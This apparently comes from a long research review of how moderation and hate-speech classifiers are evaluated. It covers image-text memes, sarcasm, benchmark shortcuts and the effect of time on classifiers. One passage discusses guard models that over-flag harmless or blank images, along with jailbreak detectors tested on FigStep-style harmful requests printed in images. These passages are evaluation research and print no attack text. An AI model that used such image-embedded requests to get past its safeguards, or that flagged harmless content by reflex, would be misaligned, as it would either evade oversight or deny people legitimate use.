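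The separate version scores two points lower when every transcript is available but keeps far more of its performance when most are missing. Breiteneder and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which the models received OCR output and had to distinguish three levels of harm. MOMENTA's F1 fell from 52.1 to 40.8, and the separate version's from 54.2 to 50.0.

Antar, Ador and colleagues (2026), in *UniSafe*, built a similar system and tested it on 500 memes from Hateful Memes. Its AUROC was 0.687 with both image and text, 0.651 with only the image and 0.649 with only the text. The small drop is weak evidence of robustness, because the system gained little from combining the two inputs. Even with both, it scored about the same as BERT did from captions alone in 2020.

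Antar and colleagues attribute the robustness mainly to "modality dropout", randomly withholding the picture or the caption during training. Without it, the image-only AUROC was 0.642 instead of 0.651. Results across their three training runs varied by roughly half that difference, so the benefit is not well established.

The design that lets the two systems cope with a missing input also limits them. The separate version adds a picture score to a caption score, and *UniSafe* does the equivalent by averaging two lists of numbers and applying a linear formula to the result. Neither can get all four crossed skunk-and-roses memes right if its picture score depends only on the animal or the flowers. The fused version can in principle learn such combinations of picture and caption, but it needs both inputs.

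### When the picture contains the caption

In practice, a picture score may depend on more than the animal or the flowers, because the caption is printed on the picture. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) compares two classifiers built on CLIP, one that receives only the meme's image and one that receives only its text. The image-only classifier had the higher AUROC on all three collections:

| Collection | Image only | Text only |
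|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 79.6 | 63.0 |
| COVID-19 memes | 92.4 | 86.7 |
| US politics memes | 68.5 | 67.9 |

The paper's explanation is that CLIP can partly read because it learned to match pictures with their accompanying text. When a photograph of a shop sign comes with a description that includes the shop's name, recognising the letters helps CLIP match the two. The numbers that represent the image already contain some information about the words, so OCR isn't needed.

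If this is right, an "image-only" classifier that receives a finished meme is still using the text. It could tell a picture of a skunk with an insulting caption from the same picture with a harmless one.

The weak results of the image-only classifiers of 2020 give this explanation some support, because their encoders were trained on labelled objects, not captions. But CLIP may also be better at recognising people, symbols and scenes. The paper does not report a direct test, which would be to cover the lettering and score the memes again.

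Tong and colleagues conclude in *Rainbow Noise* that MemeCLIP relies mostly on the caption, because its accuracy was 58.9% with the picture input switched off and 48.5% with the caption input switched off. This is compatible with the CLIP result, despite the apparent conflict. The CLIP experiment trained a classifier on images alone, which measures how much useful information the images contain, whereas switching off one input of a finished system measures how much the system depends on that input. A detector that always had a clean transcript in training would have gained little from learning to use the lettering in the picture.

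CLIP's ability to read also affects how to interpret the missing-text experiments. Breiteneder and colleagues used CLIP to represent the pictures, and the words remained in the image when the transcript was withheld. Some of the F1 of 61.0 with few transcripts may therefore come from CLIP reading the caption. The system could do worse if the lettering were illegible.

Image encoders can also miss messages that people can see. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models on 1,571 generated pictures with hateful messages hidden in ordinary scenes. Detection accuracy was below 24.5% for the classifiers and below 10.2% for the vision-language models.

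### Flagging a blank image

A guard can achieve a high detection rate by flagging too much. To test for this, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, replaced the pictures in harmful text-and-image pairs with blank ones, so that a guard which relied on the harmful picture should stop flagging the pair. They also added harmless instructions, phrased like those in known attacks, to harmless pictures.

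The table compares these results with detection rates on FigStep, a set of harmful requests printed in images. All figures are the percentage that each model flagged.

| Model | Harmful requests in images | Harmless pictures, suspicious phrasing | Blank pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 100 | 84 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 37 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 95 | 74 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 93 | 79 | 99 |
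| MiMo-V2.5 | 90 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 78 | 25 | 19 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 77 | 3 | 0 |

The ranking of the guards nearly reverses when the other columns are considered alongside the first, where MultiGuard does best and OmniGuard-7B worst. Although OmniGuard-7B misses almost a quarter of the harmful requests, its flags are more useful for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. MultiGuard flags most requests with this sort of phrasing, whether or not they are harmful.

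MultiGuard depended little on the images. It flagged about 83% of the original pairs, combining its results on the two source collections, and 79% of the pairs with blank pictures. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged more pairs with blank pictures than with the real ones, 99% against about 91%. Wang, Chen and colleagues call this "safety hallucination". However, the text in each pair seems to have stayed the same, so a simpler explanation is that the wording triggered the flags.

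One such test is not enough. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, for example, never flagged a blank picture but flagged 74% of the harmless pictures with suspicious phrasing.

Extra training can make the problem worse. After Wang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard, it flagged 97% of harmful requests in images, up from 78%. But it also flagged 47% of harmless pictures with suspicious phrasing, up from 25%, and 49% of blank pictures, up from 19%. The detection rate alone would make this look like a clear improvement.

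A model that can read the words in an image may still miss what they mean alongside the picture. The fifteen models in the main comparison flagged an average of 78% of the FigStep requests, but only 39% of the examples in SIUO, a small collection in which picture and text are each harmless alone but harmful together.

### Harmless lettering as a control

The harmless set contained mostly ordinary images, while the FigStep images consist of printed text. A guard could score well on both by treating any image full of words as an attack. Ruling this out requires harmless images of printed text in the same style.

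In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a control while testing detectors of jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They printed harmless questions in the style of FigStep and varied the font, size, colour and partial covering in the same ways for harmful and harmless images. They measured AUROC first with ordinary harmless images and then with the printed harmless questions.

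| Detector | AUROC with ordinary harmless images | AUROC with printed harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect-7B | 0.810 | 0.170 |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 0.967 | 0.592 |
| JailDAM | 0.826 | 0.545 |
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |

HiddenDetect-13B went from nearly perfect to slightly better than guessing. HiddenDetect-7B did far worse than guessing, giving the harmless image the higher score in 83% of pairs. Testing only against ordinary photographs would have greatly overestimated how well these detectors work.

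The experiment doesn't quite establish that the three older detectors had simply learned to detect printed text, because the control changed two things. Its questions were printed, and they also tend to sound dangerous because they come from XSTest, a collection built to expose exaggerated caution.

Another test in the paper suggests that the wording matters a good deal. When Jing and colleagues paired ordinary images with harmless text that contained alarming wording, JailDAM wrongly flagged 82% of the pairs, HiddenDetect-13B 54% and HiddenDetect-7B 45%. SelfGuard flagged 18%, which would still annoy many users. A third set of images, with bland sentences in the same lettering, would separate the effect of the lettering from that of the wording.

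Zhang and colleagues compared requests presented as characters and as pixels, and included both ordinary harmless requests and harmless requests that sound alarming. GuardReasoner-VL separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well in the two forms, so its result of 99 out of 100 on pixels doesn't come just from flagging images that contain words.

### From cause to frequency

Zhang and colleagues kept the wording fixed, so there is little doubt that detection fell to zero because the two text-only guards could not receive images. The evidence for a cause is weaker when an experiment changes two things at once, as the *SelfGuard* control does, or removes the transcript but leaves the lettering in the picture.

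A platform cannot estimate from these experiments alone how much harmful content it misses for this reason. It also needs to know the share of its harmful content, q, that has its words only in an image. If the guard's recall is r₁ on characters and r₂ on pixels, its overall recall is q(r₁ − r₂) lower than that of a guard with recall r₁ on both. For Llama Guard 3 8B in this test, r₁ is 0.81 and r₂ is 0, so the loss is less than one percentage point if 1% of harmful requests arrive as images and about 40 points if half do.

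These studies do not measure q. The Pinterest memes that Kirk and colleagues collected can't be used to estimate it either, because they came from searches for memes and not from a sample of harmful posts. The share will probably change over time, since people who find that a filter blocks their text can post a picture of it.

OCR errors pose a similar problem. A word error rate of 0.52 does not measure how often the errors fall on the words that matter. A transcript may still contain the slur when half the caption is garbled, or the slur may be the only word it gets wrong.

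## Tests that compare ironic with literal hostility

A classifier can receive every word of a post correctly and still misjudge it if the writer did not mean the words literally. To measure how much sarcasm reduces accuracy, a test needs both sarcastic and literal examples of hateful and harmless posts. SarcasTraps, the Turkish test set by Metin and Keküllüoğlu, includes all four combinations. Its 479 entries come from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where users write short entries under a shared title. The entries are about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, and immigrants and refugees.

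| | Literal | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 124 | 107 |
| Hateful | 154 | 94 |

Under a title about whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world, a user replies that minibus and taxi drivers do, which is sarcastic but harmless. Under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach, another user calls them brothers who got tired in the war and deserve some time by the sea. The annotators judged this reply hateful despite its friendly wording.

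### The literal entries as a reference

Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained two text encoders, BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa, on each of two existing Turkish hate speech datasets, producing four classifiers. They also gave the entries to two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, with a definition of hate speech but no examples.

The four trained classifiers had F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.87 on test data from their own training datasets, and between 0.74 and 0.83 on the literal entries from Ekşi Sözlük. Moving to a new site therefore did little harm overall, and a further drop on the sarcastic entries needs an explanation other than the change in data source.

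Sarcasm is the obvious explanation, but the sarcastic entries are not rewritten versions of the literal ones, so they might also be milder or require more knowledge of Turkish politics. A stricter test would express each hostile claim both sarcastically and literally, so that only the sarcasm differed.

### Two opposite errors

The table gives the share of entries that each classifier flagged. The figures for harmless entries follow from the published accuracy and recall.

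| Classifier (training data) | Hateful, literal | Hateful, sarcastic | Harmless, literal | Harmless, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk (SU-HS) | 79% | 37% | 15% | 14% |
| BERTurk (Mayda) | 82% | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (SU-HS) | 68% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (Mayda) | 66% | 32% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |

The trained classifiers' recall was about half as high on sarcastic hate (0.294 to 0.404) as on literal hate (0.655 to 0.818). They often missed mock praise and implied threats. Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained each of the four classifiers five times with different random starting points, and all 20 versions missed the same 23 of the 94 hateful sarcastic entries.

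GPT-4.1 still caught most of the sarcastic hate, with a recall of 0.819, but its precision fell from 0.826 to 0.566 because it flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm. Many of these false alarms were sarcastic political comments. Between them, the two language models flagged 77 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries, and both flagged 46 of those.

Classifiers with similar accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. On the sarcastic entries, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 0.622 and XLM-RoBERTa trained on SU-HS had 0.623, so each made about 76 mistakes. GPT-4.1 missed 17 hateful entries and wrongly flagged 59 harmless ones, while XLM-RoBERTa missed about 66 and wrongly flagged about 9. A platform using GPT-4.1 would therefore remove many harmless jokes, and one using XLM-RoBERTa would leave most sarcastic hate online.

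GPT-4.1 had a higher F1 score (0.670) than XLM-RoBERTa (0.421), but F1 favours the model that flags more. Flagging every sarcastic entry would score 0.637.

A better comparison subtracts the percentage of harmless entries flagged from the percentage of hateful entries flagged. The difference is zero for a classifier that flags at random. For GPT-4.1 it drops from 73 points on literal entries to 27 on sarcastic ones, and for BERTurk trained on SU-HS it drops from 64 to 23. Both models therefore lost most of their ability to tell hateful entries from harmless ones. Whether they then missed hateful entries or flagged harmless ones depended largely on how readily they flagged anything.

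### The mix of entries and the sample size

Part of GPT-4.1's fall in precision has nothing to do with sarcasm. Hateful entries make up 55% of the literal subset but only 47% of the sarcastic one, which by itself lowers precision. If π is the share of hateful entries, r is recall and f is the share of harmless entries flagged, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If the sarcastic subset had the same share of hate as the literal subset (π = 0.554), GPT-4.1's results on sarcastic entries (r = 0.819, f = 0.551) would give a precision of 0.65. The difference in the share of hate therefore accounts for about 8 of the 26 points of precision that GPT-4.1 lost, and its behaviour on sarcasm accounts for the other 18. The percentages in the table do not depend on the share of hate.

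The sample is small but large enough to support the main result, that GPT-4.1 flagged harmless entries 29 percentage points more often when they were sarcastic (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 41 points). Smaller differences, such as the 4-point gap between GPT-4.1 and BERTurk in the subtraction above, are unreliable.

None of these figures predicts precision on Ekşi Sözlük as a whole. Metin and Keküllüoğlu searched under titles where they expected hostility, so both hate and harmless jokes about hostile claims are probably much more common in SarcasTraps than elsewhere on the site.

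The results for the language models also depend on the prompt. The definition in GPT-4.1's prompt did not mention sarcasm. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that models detected implicit hate better when the prompt stated that hate can be ironic or coded. In the same study, adding a definition tended to make Llama 3 flag more harmless posts, so a fuller prompt may lead models to miss less hate but raise more false alarms.

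### A newer model on Persian tweets

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the evidence on later models is less direct. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) compared GPT-5, given no examples, with a version of Llama 3 they had trained on about 8,000 Persian tweets. Their labels separate explicit from implicit hate. The trained Llama 3 did not flag one implicit example, in which the writer calls for "British-bred mullahs" to be hanged by asking what colour of rope they would like.

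This model had an average F1 of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate, but a recall of 3.7% on implicit hate. About 7% of the hateful tweets are implicit, so the test set contains roughly 43 implicit ones. That sample is large enough to show that the model missed nearly all implicit hate, but too small to compare kinds of implicit hate with confidence.

Bokaei and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 misses less implicit hate but wrongly flags more harmless metaphors, which would match the pattern in SarcasTraps. Their evidence that it misses less implicit hate is weak. Implicit hate made up 22% of the hateful tweets that GPT-5 missed, compared with 31% for Llama 3. But this share also falls when a model misses more explicit hate, and GPT-5's overall recall was lower, at 68% against 79%. For example, if a model missed 40 implicit and 90 explicit tweets, the implicit share would be 31%. If it missed 50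 more explicit tweets, the share would fall to 22%, although the model would be no better at detecting implicit hate.

### Taking the caption off a meme

In a meme, the picture can also signal irony. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) tested how much eight vision-language models relied on the picture and on the caption. They used software to erase the caption and fill in the background. Each model then judged the whole meme, the picture alone and the caption alone.

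The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for the largest model in each of three families. The irony labels come from FigMemes, a collection of political memes, and the sarcasm labels come from Memotion 2, a more general collection. The last row gives the calculated score for labelling every meme ironic or sarcastic.

| Model | Irony: whole meme | Picture only | Caption only | Sarcasm: whole meme | Picture only | Caption only |
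|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision 32B | 61 | 42 | 59 | 63 | 47 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 60 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 65 | 23 | 62 | 63 | 43 | 60 |
| "Yes" to every meme | 56 | – | – | 63 | – | – |

Removing the caption lowered the irony scores far more than removing the picture did. This supports the paper's conclusion that the text contributes more to detecting irony, although that conclusion contradicts the paper's introduction, which describes irony and sarcasm as heavily visual.

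The last row weakens even that finding. On Memotion 2, all eight models scored between 62.6 and 63.5 on whole memes, and answering "yes" every time would score 63.4. The scores are therefore no evidence that any of the models could detect sarcasm in these memes.

Zhou and colleagues found that models were strongly biased towards finding figurative meaning. When given a list of six kinds of figurative meaning, the three largest models found at least one in almost all of the 495 memes that had none. They found fewer when either the picture or the caption was missing. Removing the caption could therefore lower F1 because a model gives fewer positive answers, even if it never used the caption to recognise irony. Separate figures for ironic and literal memes, as in SarcasTraps, would help to distinguish these explanations.

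### What a model's explanation is worth

Vision-language models can also explain their verdicts, and these explanations seem to show directly how the models handle irony. Zhou and colleagues had two people, including the paper's first author, rate the models' explanations for 90 memes. The explanations were best at covering the important words in a meme, while most models were worst at conveying what the person who posted it meant.

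Some explanations did not match the models' labels. One meme showed a determined-looking baby with the caption "Planning Like A Boss". Qwen2.5-VL 72B labelled it sarcastic, but its explanation was that the meme contained no sarcasm. Gemma 3 12B also labelled it sarcastic, citing a contrast between the baby's expression and the chaos of real planning.

Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, collected similar problems in hate detection. They ran four older models on 500 memes from Hateful Memes and read the explanations for signs of faulty reasoning:

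- Two models missed the cruelty of the caption "family trip in Mexico" on a picture of a distressed immigrant family. Claude 3 Haiku described an ordinary holiday. Qwen2 noticed the border agent and even the irony, but found nothing offensive.
- Two models flagged a harmless meme because it contained the word "Jewish", and described derogatory language that was not there.
- GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but its explanation objected to a neutral phrase from the meme's template and ignored the line that compared the scene to a shooting range.
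- LLaVA correctly flagged a misogynistic meme, but quoted a phrase that did not appear in it.

These are selected examples, and the paper does not count how often each problem occurred, so they show only that such errors happen.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe the last two cases as right answers for the wrong reasons, but the examples show only that the stated reasons were wrong. LLaVA's verdict may have come from the misogynistic words that were actually in the meme, even though its explanation quoted different words.

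Zhou and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues both asked the models for the label first and the explanation second. These models write from left to right, so the explanation could not have influenced the label. It might describe the earlier decision accurately, or it might only be a plausible justification.

Selvanayagam and Kurti prompted GPT-4o mini to give its analysis before its verdict, an order in which the analysis can affect the verdict but may not. The model identified one meme as satire about "white guilt" but classified it as hateful on the grounds that the satire belittled accountability. If this explanation is accurate, the error came from how the model defined hate, and better sarcasm detection would not have corrected it.

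Checking an explanation requires changing the meme and running the model again, as Bhaskar and colleagues did when they covered parts of memes. If removing the phrase cited in the explanation changes the verdict, that supports the explanation, especially if removing other phrases has no effect. If the verdict stays the same, the phrase was not necessary, though something else may also have been enough to produce that verdict. None of these three studies made this check. Zhou and colleagues did remove whole captions, but they did not use the results to test individual explanations.

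An unchecked explanation is still somewhat useful. If it quotes a phrase that isn't in the meme, a moderator can see the error at once. A correct explanation of the irony also shows that the model can describe it, even if something else produced its label.

The study by Selvanayagam and Kurti also shows how a scoring rule can make a model look too strict. They report in an appendix that they counted all 144 refusals as verdicts of "hateful", so their table of errors covers more memes than the model judged. Of the 217 memes listed as flagged, the model judged only 73 to be hateful and refused to judge the rest, about two thirds.

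GPT-4o mini had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.52 with refusals included. Chowdhury and colleagues measured a recall of 0.51 and a precision of 0.69 for the same model on memes from the same collection. The treatment of refusals probably explains much of the gap, though prompts and samples also differed. A platform would need both sets of figures, since it might send a meme to a human reviewer after a refusal but remove it after a verdict.

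### Shortcuts in sarcasm benchmarks

Other studies train classifiers to detect sarcasm itself in posts that combine text and pictures. A typical example is a tweet that says its author loves a city's traffic, above a photo of a traffic jam. Many of these studies use MMSD, a collection of tweets labelled as sarcastic if the author added a hashtag such as #sarcasm, and as not sarcastic otherwise.

*MMSD2.0* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that classifiers could do well on MMSD without understanding sarcasm. Sarcastic tweets contained more hashtags than non-sarcastic ones, and 81% of the emojis appeared in only one of the two groups. RoBERTa, a text encoder given only the text, had an F1 of 92.5 out of 100, compared with 84.1 for the best earlier system that used both text and pictures. *Think Twice Before You Judge* (2025) reports that a newer text-only language model also beat existing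 image-text systems on MMSD.

Qin and colleagues removed all hashtags and emojis and had people check the tweets labelled as not sarcastic. On this new version, MMSD2.0, RoBERTa's F1 fell to 76.2, while that of their own image-text model dropped only from 85.6 to 84.1.

The relabelling changed only 78 of the 2,409 test labels, so most of RoBERTa's drop in performance probably came from the missing hashtags and emojis. Some of these were legitimate clues, so removing them took away real evidence as well as shortcuts. For example, a reader who couldn't see the picture in the traffic tweet could still tell from the hashtag #traffic_jam why the praise was sarcastic.

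*Dynamic Gated Cross-Modal Fusion with Sarcastic-aware Contrastive Regularization for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports MMSD2.0 results for a newer model, GPT-5.4. Without examples, GPT-5.4 reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the paper's own trained classifier and 76.5% for BERT, which used only the text.

This looks like a failure to notice sarcasm, but the detailed scores point the other way. Let r be the share of sarcastic tweets that GPT-5.4 labelled correctly, and s the share of other tweets. The test set has 1,037 sarcastic tweets and 1,372 others, so the published accuracy and average recall give two equations:

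(1037r + 1372s) / 2409 = 0.7285 and (r + s) / 2 = 0.7578.

The solution is r ≈ 0.97 and s ≈ 0.55, which means GPT-5.4 correctly labelled nearly all the sarcastic tweets but also labelled about 45% of the others sarcastic. Its errors resemble those of the models that attributed hidden meanings to literal memes. As in the HarMeme comparison, the trained classifiers had the advantage of learning from the dataset's own labels.

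Attempts to build better benchmarks can introduce new shortcuts. In *MMSD3.0*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected posts with several pictures from Twitter and Amazon without selecting them by hashtag. They also added 1,444 posts written by an AI model, all labelled sarcastic. These make up about a third of the sarcastic posts, so a classifier can improve its score a lot by recognising the AI model's style.

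The results suggest that this may be happening. The best system caught 98% of the AI-written sarcastic posts in the test set, but its other published scores imply that it caught only about 73% of those written by people. The AI-written posts may instead be more obvious, because another model picked each one from three candidates, partly for how clear the sarcasm was. Either way, the AI-written posts inflate the overall score. Zhao and colleagues do report results for the two kinds of post separately, which makes the problem visible.

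Other test sets may also let classifiers score well without recognising sarcasm. According to *Teaching Sarcasm* (2025), the RedEval collection takes its sarcastic posts from Reddit's sarcasm forum and its non-sarcastic posts from forums such as "aww" and "pics". A classifier could do quite well on it by labelling posts about cute animals as sincere. *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion* (2025) found shortcuts in MUStARD++, another sarcasm benchmark, and built a version without them.

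### When people disagree about irony

All of these scores depend on people's judgements of what a writer meant, and people often disagree about irony. One could therefore object that GPT-4.1's apparent errors on the harmless jokes in SarcasTraps match how some readers would interpret those jokes.

This objection can be tested by measuring how often annotators disagree. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement between annotators and Dₑ is the rate expected by chance. The SarcasTraps alphas are 0.755 for hate and 0.659 for sarcasm. If Dₑ is estimated from the shares of hateful and sarcastic entries in the final set, two annotators at first disagreed about hate on roughly 12% of entries and about sarcasm on roughly 17%.

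The paper does not report the most relevant figure, agreement about hate for the sarcastic entries alone, but a worst case can be calculated by assuming that every disagreement about hate concerned a sarcastic entry. Two annotators would then disagree on about 29% of those entries. Each disputed entry has one dissenter among the three annotators, so an average annotator would differ from the majority on about 15% of the sarcastic entries, whereas GPT-4.1 differed from the final labels on 38%.

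Disagreement among these annotators therefore cannot explain most of GPT-4.1's errors. A more varied group might disagree more, since two of the annotators wrote the paper and the third was a student in the same laboratory. *iSarcasm* (2019) cites research that found more disagreement about sarcasm between Indian and American annotators than between annotators of the same nationality. It also points out that outside annotators may miss what a writer intended, so its labels reflect the writers' own intentions.

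The objection is stronger for memes. The three annotators of FigMemes reached only 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure of agreement. Zhou and colleagues also describe two memes that are labelled as not sarcastic in Memotion 2. Models called them sarcastic and gave reasons that both raters found convincing. Counting such answers as errors makes the models look worse than they are.

Agreement figures from different datasets are hard to compare. MMSD2.0 reports agreement of 0.81 on sarcasm, but its annotators first had to pass a test on 100 selected examples, which favours people who share the researchers' view. In the Persian tweets, agreement on sarcasm and other figurative language was 0.55. Annotators there disagreed mostly about whether a remark was hateful or merely critical, so recognising sarcasm better would not have settled those disputes.

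Some newer datasets keep every annotator's answer rather than a single label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a report on a competition about learning from disagreement, describes one with 18,778 pairs of posts and replies in nine languages, where 506 people judged whether the replies were ironic. An English irony corpus described in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) has 74 annotators balanced by gender and nationality. Researchers can use such data to test whether a model predicts how many readers will see irony. A hate speech test could also keep every answer and report errors separately for posts on which annotators agreed and those on which they disagreed.

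## Tests that train on older text and score newer text

A moderation classifier in use always scores posts that are newer than its training data. Most benchmark scores don't reflect this, because researchers usually shuffle a labelled collection and set aside part of it, often a fifth, for testing. The training and test posts therefore come from the same weeks and often concern the same events.

A time split puts every training post before some date and every test post after it. Suppose a collection of newspaper comments runs from January 2019 to June 2020. A random split would put many comments about lockdowns in the training data as well as the test data. A split at the end of 2019 would leave them only in the test data, so its score would better estimate how well the classifier would have worked for the newspaper in spring 2020.

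The difference between the two scores can have causes other than language change. The newer posts may be harder to judge, the training set may be smaller, or the share of harmful posts may have changed.

### Rolling windows and equal-sized controls

To see how quickly performance falls, researchers cut a collection into time windows, train one classifier on each window and test it on all the others. The result is a table of scores by training period and test period. These F1 scores are invented to show how to read one:

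| Trained on posts from | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 2024 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2025 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Along the top row, the 2023 classifier drops from 0.80 to 0.62, which looks like 18 points of decay. But the last column shows that even a classifier trained on 2025 posts reaches only 0.70 on that year. Old training data therefore cost 8 points, and the other 10 reflect a harder test. (Where the training and test years match, the researcher has to hold back some posts from training.)

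*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) recommends reading such tables by column for this reason. It fixes the test period, varies the training period and keeps all the training sets the same size.

A simpler design needs only two classifiers. One trains only on posts from the older period. The other, the control, trains on the same number of posts, but some come from the newer period. Both then score the same newer posts, which were in neither training set. In *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises*, Pramanick, Beck and colleagues (2022) drew half of the control's training tweets from each period. Because the training sets are the same size, the control can't do better because of extra data. It could still do better for a narrower reason than learning up-to-date language, such as training on other comments from the same thread.

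Pramanick and colleagues also ran a test that imitates regular retraining, which is closer to how a platform would work. They split each collection into ten consecutive parts, trained on everything up to a certain point, used the next part to choose the best version of the model, and tested on the part after that. The training set grows at every step, so a rising score may only reflect more data.

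### A lower F1 from the same classifier

None of these designs deals with label shift, a change in the share of posts that are harmful. For example, a classifier that catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones might screen 10,000 posts in each of two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 2,000 (20%) | 500 (5%) |
| Harmful posts flagged | 1,600 | 400 |
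| Harmless posts flagged | 400 | 475 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 for harmful posts | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| F1 for harmless posts | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The classifier has the same error rates on harmful and harmless posts as before, but its F1 for harmful posts falls by 22 points and its F1 for harmless posts rises slightly. If a paper reports both changes, the first thing to check is whether the proportion of harmful posts has changed.

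For a harmful share π, a recall r and a share f of harmless posts flagged,

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f).

A researcher can therefore put each period's r and f into this formula with the same π, or sample the test posts so that each period has the same share of harm. Comparing r and f directly is easier still. The share of hate in the training data also matters, because a classifier trained on little hate tends to flag less.

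### German newspaper comments before and during COVID-19

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) used 256,173 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had checked every comment before publication and rejected 6.6%. The classifiers were an old type that represents a comment by how often it uses each of 3,000 common words and word pairs.

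One classifier was trained on comments from the first year. A control was trained on an equally large sample from the whole period, about a third of which came from the test months. On comments from November 2019 onwards, the control had an F1 of 0.632, and the classifier trained on older comments had an F1 of 0.590.

The drop looks much larger in the monthly results, where F1 fell to 0.473 by June 2020. But the control's F1 also fell by 12 points. Justen and colleagues suggest that the control had too many old comments in its training data, which is possible. Another possible explanation is that the share of rejected comments varied from month to month, since the team balanced rejected and accepted comments only across the whole collection.

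The published recall figures help separate the two. They must be averages of the recall for rejected comments and the recall for accepted ones, because the June F1 scores are lower than both precision and recall, which can't happen for a single class. This average does not depend on the share of comments in each class, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Month | F1: older training data | F1: control | Average recall: older training data | Average recall: control |
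|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.661 | 0.693 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.659 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.603 | 0.677 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.605 | 0.666 |

The control hardly changed by this measure. The classifier with older training data lost about five points between January and March, when the pandemic reached Germany, and then stayed level rather than declining steadily. The June figures for both classifiers are also consistent with a test set in which one kind of comment outnumbered the other by nearly three to one, compared with a nearly even split in November. Much of the fall in F1 after March therefore seems to come from the change in the mix of comments.

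New vocabulary clearly caused the step. "Corona" appeared 123 times in the comments of January and February and 3,019 times in those of March and April. A classifier that works from a fixed list of words cannot use a word that was missing from its training data. Five points is a large loss for a classifier that started only about 16 points above guessing.

In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues split the collection into five four-month windows of 5,007 comments each. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when a classifier scored a later window than the one it was trained on, but fell little or not at all when it scored an earlier one. They suggest this is because vocabulary from older news persists in later comments. That is plausible, but the last window was also the one with unusual class shares. If that made it harder to classify, classifiers would again seem to lose more going forward than going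 back.

### Large, small and missing drops

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a longer span of data brings a larger loss in performance, as it should if classifiers always decay with time. They used five collections in four languages and compared a random split with a chronological one. The chronological split kept the share of abusive posts the same in training and test data, so a change in that share cannot explain the results. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for a standard text encoder trained on each collection.

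| Collection | Time span | Random split | Chronological split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | −16.9 |
| Italian tweets, immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | −9.7 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | −0.8 |
| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | −0.7 |
| English tweets, abuse in general | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | −0.5 |

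Jin and colleagues write that longer spans bring larger losses. Four of the collections roughly fit that rule. The Chinese one covers by far the longest period, but scores on it fell by less than a point, so a long span alone is evidently not enough to cause a large loss.

They found a better explanation in how the posts were collected. The search terms for the first English collection included the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show. Tweets about the show's contestants make up much of the abuse in the later part of the data but are nearly absent from the earlier part. Annotators had labelled complaints about a contestant called Kat as sexist, and a classifier whose training data didn't include her name missed them. The Chinese collection came from general searches such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", so its subjects changed less.

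To test this explanation, Jin and colleagues deleted words tied to particular topics, including the names from the show, and retrained a hate-speech version of the encoder. The gap between the splits shrank from 12.9 points to 9.7. The three quarters of the gap that remained does not necessarily count against the explanation, because the tweets about the show stayed in the test set without their most informative words. If a classifier doesn't recognise Kat's name, deleting it doesn't make those tweets easier to classify. A more direct test would remove those tweets and score the rest.

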